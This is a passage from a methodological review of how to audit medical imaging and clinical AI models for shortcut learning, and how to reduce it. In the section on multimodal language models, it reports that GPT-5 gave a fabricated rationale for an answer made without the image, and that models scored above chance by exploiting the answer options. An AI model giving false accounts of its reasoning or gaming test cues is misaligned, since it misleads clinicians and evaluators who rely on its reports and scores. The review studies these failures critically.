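The disease can distort this score. A network might use a cloudy lung to predict that a film has the mark, because marked patients are more often sick, without detecting the mark. When the disease causes what appears in the input, the researchers therefore train one attribute predictor on the sick and another on the healthy. They don't split the data this way when the input determines the label, because splitting can create an association that doesn't otherwise exist. For example, if injury and infection are unrelated but both can kill, then among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection.

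Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

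The researchers had resized every image to the same size before the audit, but a network could still detect the original size. Size and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no association with malignancy in this dataset, so using it would not improve a model's predictions. Age was somewhat less informative than image size and much harder to detect from the images.

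A utility of 0.05 doesn't measure how much damage an attribute could do. To estimate that, Drenkow and colleagues insert an artificial mark that a network can detect every time. They start with a mark that matches the label perfectly, then flip it in a random share of the images to reduce its utility. They train a disease model on these images and test it twice, once with the same relationship between mark and label and once with that relationship reversed. When the mark had the same utility as the most informative real attributes, the reversal lowered the AUROC by about 0.2. They call this an approximate upper bound, but it applies to one attribute at a time, and a model that relied on several could lose more.

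The text audit covered 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins, which annotators had classified for three kinds of stigmatising language. For two of the three, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black.

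For tabular data, the researchers audited 34,386 intensive care records with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. Detectability is of little use here because the model receives many of these entries directly, so the auditor has to judge them by their utility and meaning. A missing temperature, for example, may reflect what staff chose to measure.

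High scores on both measures show that a dataset offers a possible shortcut, but a model trained on it may not rely on that attribute. The attribute may also be a legitimate predictor. At hospital A, for example, the lung sign has the same utility as the scanner mark. Drenkow and colleagues accept that telling useful features from flaws takes expert knowledge.

An audit can score only recorded attributes, and a low score for one attribute doesn't show that it is uninformative in combination with others. Suppose that two hospitals have the same number of sick patients, but one uses its portable scanner mostly for the sick and the other mostly for the healthy. In the combined data, neither the scanner nor the hospital alone predicts disease, so each can have a utility of zero. Together they could be as informative as the mark at hospital A. An auditor who suspects such a pair can score it as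 a single attribute.

### Predicting without the relevant anatomy

Another way to audit a dataset is to withhold the evidence of disease and test how well a model can still predict the diagnosis. The simplest version gives a model only metadata. Badgeley and colleagues did this for hip fractures, and their model based on hospital process variables outperformed the one based on the X-ray.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset to train logistic regressions on only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The AUROC was 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for a collapsed lung, 0.72 for fluid around the lungs and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. If an image model does no better than this, its performance is not evidence that it uses anything else in the image.

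The researchers then blacked out the lungs and retrained a neural network on the altered films. In the strictest version, they removed a rectangle around the lungs, which can also remove the heart. The network's AUROC was still 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid. A radiology resident who examined a sample of films without lungs found only 2 of the 35 abnormalities in them.

These networks were trained on altered films, so their results show only that the rest of the film contains information about the diagnosis. To test whether an ordinary network uses that information, Sourget and colleagues gave altered films to networks trained on whole ones. For all five conditions, the networks did better on films without the lungs than on films with only the lungs. With only the lungs, the AUROC for some conditions was near or below 0.5.

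Shortcuts and the masks may each explain part of this result. Fluid collects around the lungs and the heart lies between them, so a mask that follows the outline of the lungs can remove real evidence from the lungs-only films and leave it in the films without lungs. Performance improved considerably when the researchers kept the whole rectangle. A network trained on whole films was also not trained on lungs against a black background. Its representations of whole films were less similar to those of lungs-only films (0.76, where 1 means the same direction) than to those of films without lungs (0.90).

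The external test is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Networks trained on PadChest films without the lungs had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on NIH films, as one would expect if they had learned peculiarities of PadChest. But the researchers tested them on whole films, so part of the drop may have occurred because the test images included the lungs. Networks trained on whole PadChest films also did poorly on NIH films, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

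For glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, the masking test at first found no problem. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs, networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUROC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle around the disc was missing. With only the disc, the AUROC was 0.78.

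Sourget and colleagues then checked whether the networks were using the right property of the disc. Doctors compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones, the AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, so the network seems to have treated a larger disc as a sign of disease. It may have learned the size from the edge of the mask, which a network trained on whole photographs never receives, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary glaucoma models.

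Masking can miss shortcuts inside the region doctors care about. It can show that something outside the region predicts the label, but it can't identify what.

### Different patients under one label

An auditor can compare a trained model's errors across groups of patients. Patients who share a label such as "collapsed lung" can differ widely, and a model may perform well on average but poorly for some of them. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

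Their best-known example involves chest drains, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs. A network trained on NIH chest X-rays detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but the AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the network did worst on the patients whom an alarm could help most.

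A model's overall sensitivity depends on how many patients in the test have already had treatment. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, and a model detects 95% of those with a drain but only 40% of those without one. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it would be 40% in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet.

The difference in AUROC suggests that the network relied on drains but doesn't prove it, because doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see. An auditor could also check films of patients who have a drain to remove fluid but no collapsed lung. A model that relies on drains should raise more false alarms for these patients than for patients with neither. Editing the drain out of the film would be a more direct test.

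Testing a model on subgroups requires finding them first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that clinicians list and label important subtypes in advance, or that an auditor look for patterns among the model's errors. They also tried clustering algorithms, which group similar cases without anyone naming the groups. OODSelect doesn't need named groups either. Subgroup tests also include comparing tumours with the same MSI status and scoring a sepsis model only on data from before a doctor's first order.

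### How many cases a subgroup needs

Sensitivity in a small group is hard to measure. If $s$ is the true sensitivity and $n$ is the number of patients in the group who have the disease, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At a true sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 16 percentage points with 25 cases and 4 points with 400. The formula is only approximate in small samples, but a more accurate one gives a similar result, with a range of about 61% to 91% for the true sensitivity of a model that detects 20 of 25 cases. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" for such a group could therefore have missed a large difference.

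How precisely an audit can estimate sensitivity in a subgroup depends on how many of its patients have the disease. In the Boston chest X-rays, 3.4% of films show a collapsed lung. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the patients and has the same rate of disease, an auditor would need about 7,400 films to expect 25 cases from it and about 118,000 to expect 400. Searching several years of records for cases in that group takes less work. This gives a fair estimate of sensitivity, but not of the proportion of alarms that are correct, because the sample no longer has the usual share of healthy patients.

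Testing more groups raises the chance of a false finding. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level and none of them really differs, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A surprising gap therefore needs confirmation in new patients.

A confirmed gap shows that the model works less well for one group, but the cause may be harder cases or worse labels rather than a shortcut. If there is no gap and the margins of error are narrow, the model works about equally well in the groups the auditor compared. It may still rely on a shortcut that is equally common in all of them. For example, comparing women with men will not reveal that a model relies on a hospital watermark if the watermark predicts COVID-19 equally well for both.

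### Changing the input

A more direct test is to change one part of the input, keep the rest the same and compare the model's answers. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the side markers on X-rays, and D'Amour and colleagues did it by shifting the times in hospital records.

If the model's answer changes after an auditor edits a feature, the model relies on that feature, provided that the edit did not damage anything else. The model may give the same answer after the edit because it uses the feature only for other patients, or because it can get the same information from another feature. For example, a network that can recognise a hospital from either a watermark or the scanner's noise may give the same answer after an auditor removes the watermark. An auditor can also test only the features that someone thinks of changing.

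Input tests are especially useful for large general-purpose AI models because outside auditors rarely have access to the training data. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that accept both text and images. The scores here come from the September 2025 preprint. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

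The models answered multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question combined a short case description with one or more images, such as X-rays or skin photographs. Gu and colleagues first removed the images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
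| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Most models lost little accuracy on the JAMA questions when the images were removed, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images. A doctor might also answer many of these questions from the description alone, so the result isn't evidence of a shortcut either. Gu and colleagues count it as shortcut learning when a model diagnoses pneumonia from a productive cough and fever without interpreting the film. That use of the term seems too broad, because doctors use these symptoms too, and their link to pneumonia isn't specific to one hospital.

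### Questions that require the image

The test by Gu and colleagues avoids this objection because it uses 175 NEJM questions that, according to clinicians, require the image. The text of these questions gives almost no help and may be only a request for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67% and 37%, and o3 62% and 38%. Random guessing among the five options would give 20% on average and between about 14% and 26% in 95% of such tests, so luck is a poor explanation for the scores without images.

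GPT-4o scored only 3% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing X-ray, but the scoring counted it as an error. An auditor should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

To find out what the other models were using, the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 38% to 20%, the score expected from guessing, once all four wrong options had changed. Its advantage over guessing therefore depended on the original options. GPT-5 may have been trained on the published questions and recognised the options, or it may have learned how question writers choose wrong answers. This is good evidence of a shortcut, though it works only in tests, where the possible answers are listed. A hospital might still be misled by the inflated score.

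With the images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66% to 91%, probably because unrelated conditions are easy to rule out. A multiple-choice score therefore depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are.

Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised scores by 5 to 8 points. Removing one of five options would raise a random guesser's score from 20% to 25%, so the models may have ignored "Unknown" and guessed among the other four. The prompt required them to reply with one of the options, but this allowed "Unknown" as an answer.

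The evidence that models rely on the order of the options is weaker. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5 gave 10 fewer correct answers without the images and 8 more with them. They take the drop as a sign of a shortcut and say the rise may be random, although the two changes are similar in size. Scores without images fell for every model they tested this way, but the models all answered the same 175 questions, so the results are not independent.

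### Swapping the image

Gu and colleagues replaced each image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They conclude that many models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the image in context.

The scores don't establish that. A model that ignored the new image would mostly have repeated its old answers and scored far below 50%, so these models must have used the new image in many of the questions. Some of the remaining errors could come from memorised answers, and others from new images that were harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Counting how many wrong answers matched the original answer would help separate these explanations.

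Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable substitute for these tests. GPT-5 produced a fabricated rationale when asked to explain an answer it had given without the image.

These scores don't measure how well models released since the preprint use images. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* covers 16 language models, but the latest version for which it gives a date is from June 2025. It usefully tests robustness in open-ended health conversations as well as in multiple-choice questions, where the options can help a model find the answer. Tests of newer models should also use unpublished questions, because a model may have memorised those that are online.

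The changes should also resemble something that happens in care. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, warns that test data don't always match routine clinical data in structure and completeness. In a hospital, an image can go missing when an upload fails, so a useful test is whether the model then requests the image or guesses. For a chest X-ray model, an auditor could check whether the predicted risk changes between films of the same patient taken a short time apart on two scanners.

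## Auditing which features the model uses

Changing one feature and checking whether the prediction changes works well when an auditor already suspects a particular marker or entry. Other methods score every feature at once or examine the model's internal representation. Auditors often use them to look for shortcuts that nobody suspected, but their results are easier to misread.

### Importance scores when features are correlated

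Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling one feature's values among patients, can mislead when features are correlated. For example, a model might predict strokes from systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the pressures when the heart contracts and when it relaxes. One patient has a reading of 180/110 and another 95/60. If the shuffle swaps their systolic values, the first patient's reading becomes 95/110, which is impossible because systolic pressure is always the higher of the two. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's prediction depends on how it extrapolates.

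The resulting scores can be absurdly large. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a regression with interaction terms fitted to Boston house values. Shuffling one variable raised the average squared error by about 220. The house values have a variance of only 84, so predicting the average for every house would have been more accurate. Allowing only plausible combinations of values reduced the rise to 0.72. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features by averaging over many combinations of them, had the same problem. To explain the prediction for a house worth 8.8 on the dataset's scale, it used intermediate predictions as low as −1,000. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

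There are two common alternatives to free shuffling. Conditional permutation replaces a feature only with values that are plausible given the patient's other features. Refitting trains a new model without the feature and compares the errors. Suppose that two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and that a linear model gives each a weight $\beta$ of 1, which is correct. Using results for linear models from Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the rise in squared error for either feature is:

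| Method | Formula | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shuffling | $2\beta^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$ | 2 | 0.38 |
| Refitting without the feature | $\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$ | 1 | 0.19 |

Borgonovo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten features. When the correlation between two of them rose from 0 to 0.9, their conditional importance fell from 0.167 to 0.033. Free shuffling still gave about 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, and a higher value for a random forest.

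Borgonovo and colleagues treat the lower value as the truth, which is right for measuring how much information a feature adds to the others. An auditor looking for shortcuts instead needs to know how much the model relies on the feature. In the table, the model's weight on the feature is 1 whatever the correlation. If the feature becomes random at a new hospital, the squared error there rises by 2, not by 0.38. Refitting is even less suited to the audit because it produces a different model, whose weight on the remaining feature is 1.9 instead of 1.

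Free shuffling is therefore useful for a suspected shortcut if the new combinations could occur somewhere. Only a minority of sick patients at hospital A have films with the lung sign but no scanner mark, but such films would be routine at a hospital without portable scanners. In contrast, shuffling systolic and diastolic blood pressure separately can produce a reading of 95/110, which can't occur at any hospital.

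Near-duplicate features can make all three methods understate a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a record contains both the ward and the scanner, and each ward has its own scanner. A linear model could put a weight of 1 on the scanner, which would then have an importance of 2 under free shuffling. If the model instead put a weight of 0.5 on each feature, its predictions would be the same, but each feature would have an importance of only 0.5. Conditional permutation and refitting would score both features near zero, because either can replace the other. An auditor can avoid this by shuffling the two columns together, which gives the full importance of 2.

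Conditional permutation also needs a model of how the features depend on one another. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature by rank so that it follows a normal distribution, predict it from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They prove that this preserves the joint distribution if the transformed features are jointly normal. Health records full of yes/no entries and missing values often won't meet that condition.

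### Saliency maps and planted shortcuts

A saliency map gives every pixel a score for its effect on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_p$, which estimates how much the output $f$ changes when pixel $p$ changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the layers. A map can show where a model is sensitive but not which property of that area matters. If a glaucoma model's map highlights the optic disc, for example, the model could be using the disc's size or the hollow at its centre.

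To test such maps, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models by adding signals to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The networks sorted the hand X-rays into five bone-age categories, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the X-rays of children before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background.

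They then confirmed that the networks relied on the signal by adding it to images that a network had not placed in the target category and counting how many moved into that category. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and category.

The researchers compared maps using a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1 and two random images a score close to 0. When the X-ray contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps resembled an ideal map highlighting only the tag. For hand X-rays, the similarity to this ideal map was 0.65 to 0.67 with three of the methods and 0.81 with guided backpropagation. An auditor who suspected that the network relied on the tag could therefore have used the maps to confirm it.

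But the maps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and the ideal map ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. For dog photographs, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the network with the shortcut (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

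An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may examine only films without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from normal and shortcut networks on untagged films, and concluded that the maps would not alert the auditor to a problem. Their results support this less clearly than the text suggests. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, which they class as weak. However, an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and even with one, a difference between maps of an untagged film wouldn't identify the tag as the cause.

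A study tested this more directly by asking 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed model was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before, and some were told in advance about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. TCAV measures how the model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with examples, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

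| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who had an explanation were less confident in the shortcut model than people without an explanation, but no group rejected it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. TCAV also produced fewer false alarms than the maps, but it can test only concepts someone has defined, and it failed on the blur.

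*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing every type of explanation on this task. Even when the score is high, a difference a computer can measure between two models' explanations may mean little to a person looking at one model.

### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

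A counterfactual image is a real image altered in a way that changes the model's prediction. It can reveal changes in colour or texture across the whole image, which a saliency map is unlikely to identify.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this method on five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an earlier version of a product approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitates the winner of a 2020 competition. (The work appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, but the results here come from the preprint.)

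For each classifier, the researchers trained a separate image generator on each of two collections. One had 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows deeper layers of the skin, and the other had 889 ordinary clinical photographs. From each real image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Training rewarded images that were realistic, stayed close to the original and received the intended classification. The researchers also changed an existing method so that the generator would learn to alter only what affected the classifier's output.

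They compared the two generated images with each other instead of with the original. If the generator slightly smoothed everything it produced, for instance, both images would be smoother, so nobody would mistake the smoothing for a feature the classifier used.

The researchers removed failed images and those with visible artefacts. Two dermatologists then independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which image was which. They judged which was more likely to be a melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Across thousands of images, the researchers counted how often each difference appeared and whether it was more common in the benign or the malignant version.

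The most frequent difference was the darkness of the lesion. Darker lesions looked more malignant to the classifiers, as they do to dermatologists, except to ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. Other differences were in the surrounding skin:

- Pinker skin moved predictions towards benign for some classifiers and towards malignant for others. The dermatologists noted a pinker background in one of the two versions in up to 42% of SIIM-ISIC's dermatoscope pairs.
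- Hair usually went with benign predictions on dermatoscope images but sometimes with malignant ones on clinical photographs.
- More textured skin went with benign predictions for Scanoma and ModelDerm.
- Darker surrounding skin went with malignant predictions. It was the second most frequent difference in clinical photographs, and was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

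The last result could mean that the classifiers rate lesions on dark skin as more dangerous. It could also reflect lighting or camera settings, because the generator can change these along with skin tone. The images alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers checked one finding directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a known amount and recording the predictions. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign, lowering its output by as much as 0.17, and shifted Scanoma's toward malignant. Both results matched the counterfactuals. This is good evidence that the classifiers rely on colour balance, which depends on the camera and the light. The evidence for the other attributes is weaker because no established technique could change hair or a pigment pattern without changing anything else.

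How often a difference appears depends on how common the attribute is, how easily the generator can draw it and whether dermatologists notice it, so frequency doesn't measure how strongly a classifier relies on the attribute. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss patterns they have no name for. Closer agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often on both collections, but other classifiers predicted melanoma better.

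Later generators produce more convincing images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal scans from real ones. Realistic counterfactuals are easier to interpret, but they may still contain changes that had no effect on the model.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) altered images of bowel tumours to change a classifier's predicted MSI status, then tested the altered images on three other classifiers, each built on a different foundation model. The predictions of all three changed in the intended direction. This is evidence that the edits resemble real differences between tumours with and without MSI, but the check can mislead an auditor looking for shortcuts. A counterfactual that correctly revealed one model's peculiar shortcut might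 not affect the other models, and models that had all learned the same shortcut from the same slides would agree.

### Probes and the test of Brown and colleagues

The new-layer test that Glocker and colleagues criticised is also called a probe. A successful probe shows only that a model encodes an attribute, such as age.

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with models trained to detect fluid around the lungs in NIH chest X-rays. Some models learned from data in which age and fluid were strongly associated, and others from data in which the researchers had removed the association. The researchers then compared models from the two groups whose probes predicted age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The models' error rates differed by an average of 47% per decade of age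 in the first group and 1.6% in the second. An auditor who measured only how strongly these models encoded age could not have identified which ones treated age groups differently.

Their alternative is to change the strength of the encoding and see whether fairness changes with it:

1. Add a second output to the disease model, so that the shared layers learn to predict both the disease and the patient's age.
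2. Multiply the age output's effect on the shared layers by a factor $\lambda$. Each training step then changes their weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

   where $\eta$ is the step size and each $L$ is a loss. A positive $\lambda$ strengthens the encoding of age, zero gives ordinary training, and a negative $\lambda$ makes the layers worse at predicting age.
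3. Train models with 25 values of $\lambda$ and five random seeds each, which gives 125 models.
4. Measure each model's AUROC, how well a new probe can predict age from its representation, and how much its error rates vary with age. Discard models that perform too poorly (an AUROC below 0.8 for fluid).
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the remaining models.

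Unfairness is measured by fitting two curves for how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age, one among the sick and one among the healthy. The unfairness score $s$ is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring direction. A ten-year age difference multiplies the odds of a positive prediction by about $e^{10s}$, so a score of 0.02 means the odds change by about 22% per decade.

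In the table below, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, association strengthened | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid, association removed | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The three results for fluid are the best support for the method, because the researchers controlled the association and the correlation changed as expected. Patients with fluid were on average three years older than those without it in the original data, and 11 years older in the strengthened version. In the experiment on enlarged hearts, which used Stanford X-rays, some of the models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

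The acne result comes from a model that classifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients. The model encoded age strongly and detected acne much less often in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut, since changing the encoding did not change fairness significantly. They suggest that acne may look different or be labeled less accurately in older patients.

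That conclusion is too firm. The correlation for acne (0.18) is close to the one for fluid in the original data (0.22), which Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut. Only the fluid correlation has a p-value below 0.05, but the two correlations are not reliably different. The p-value depends partly on how many models the researchers train, so the acne result might also have become significant with more models. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure the strength of the shortcut.

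The test still improves on the correlations that Yang and colleagues reported, because Brown and colleagues changed the encoding deliberately. However, the change may have other effects. A negative $\lambda$ can damage features that the model needs to detect disease, and in the original fluid data the fairer models were also less accurate. The method also requires retraining, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished product. A positive result concerns the training procedure and the fairness of its models on that dataset, and doesn't show whether accuracy would fall at another hospital.

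### Where in the network a shortcut appears

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for the layers of a network in which a shortcut emerges. They used prediction depth, the earliest layer at which a simple classifier gives the network's final answer and keeps giving it in all later layers. An image that the network classifies easily has a small depth. For example, in a twelve-layer network, a film might have a depth of three if the network relies on a text label and ten if it relies on a faint opacity.

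The researchers combined this with KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and isolated the layers involved across several shortcuts, architectures and datasets. They also found a correlation between a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which it appeared and how much the model relied on it.

If the model settles on an answer in an unusually early layer, that could help an auditor choose which films to inspect. It would not prove that the model used a shortcut, because an obvious sign of disease can also settle the answer early. The auditor could also miss a shortcut based on a subtle scanner signature, which the model might need many layers to detect.

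### When detectors disagree

Every detector misses some shortcuts, so an auditor could run many and count how many flag one. *SHORTKIT-ML*, the 2026 software framework that defines shortcuts by encoding, combines more than 20 methods and tests 13 of them on representations of chest X-rays from Stanford (CheXpert) and Boston (MIMIC-CXR).

The developers first tested the detectors on artificial data with no shortcut, and three of the 12 raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated these false alarms. That rule caught every shortcut the developers planted except the weakest, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups.

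On the Stanford films, between six and eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and six or seven flagged age and race. Without the three that always raise an alarm, the counts fall to between three and five of ten for sex and three or four for age and race. The detectors disagreed in several ways:

- Linear probes found sex in most of the representations but never race or age, while a clustering method flagged all three.
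- Two detectors that compare the groups' averages found even the weakest planted shortcut in artificial data but never flagged anything in the X-rays.
- Three detectors based on how a model learns flagged nothing in the full X-ray datasets, although one of them worked on photographs of faces.
- Age and race produced identical patterns of alarms within every network. The developers attribute this to their fixed thresholds, which can hide real differences.

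The developers suggest that networks encode sex in a simple, linear form and race in a more scattered one, so that different detectors find different attributes. This is plausible, and it would mean that a network may encode an attribute even when a linear probe fails to find it. False alarms could also explain some of the disagreement. A fourth detector, which looks for patterns in frequencies, also raised an alarm every time on artificial data with 512 dimensions, and RAD-DINO, one of the main networks, produces 768. If that detector is excluded as well, only the clustering method flagged race in RAD-DINO's representation of the Boston films.

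Counting alarms can also understate good evidence. In the same representation, a probe identified sex with an F1 score of 0.99, but only six of 13 detectors raised an alarm. One detector with a known false-alarm rate can be more informative than a majority that includes detectors which always raise an alarm. The developers caution that agreement among detectors doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on the attribute.

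### Combining the methods

A good audit first finds candidate features and then tests them, as the skin-lesion work did. Dermatologists noticed pinkness in the counterfactuals without being told to look for it, and the researchers then tested its effect by changing the colour directly. Clusters of errors or films with an unusually small prediction depth could also supply candidates. For an attribute such as age, which cannot be edited cleanly out of an X-ray, developers could vary how strongly the model encodes it, as Brown and colleagues did.

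When both steps agree, they can establish that the audited model relies on a feature in the kind of images tested. If the developers plan to retrain the model, the auditor should repeat the edit on copies trained with other seeds, because a new copy may rely on a different feature. Whether the reliance will cause errors depends on the clinic where the model is used next. If that clinic's cameras produce pinker images, DeepDerm could miss more melanomas, while Scanoma could lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

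An audit that finds no shortcuts is harder to interpret than one that finds some, because its result applies only to features that the tests could have detected. For example, dermatologists can't describe a scanner signature that they can't see.

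## Reducing reliance on shortcuts

To reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, developers can change the training data, the loss function, the model's internal representation or its output probabilities. Most methods work only if someone has already identified the shortcut, and many also need its value for every patient in the training data.

### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut and the disease are unrelated, with sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals, scanners and period. This helped DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors more than cropping the X-rays did. Compton and colleagues found that adding hospitals without balancing them can create a new shortcut.

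If the data already exist, developers can reweight them. At hospital A, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it have the scanner mark. Each patient with label $y$ and mark status $z$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

Half of all patients are sick, so a marked sick patient gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an unmarked sick patient gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted counts are then equal:

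| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 800 × 0.625 = 500 | 200 × 2.5 = 500 |
| No mark | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 800 × 0.625 = 500 |

In the weighted data, the risk is 80% for patients with the lung sign and 20% for patients without it, whether or not the mark is present. Using the mark no longer lowers the loss, so training does not push the model to use it.

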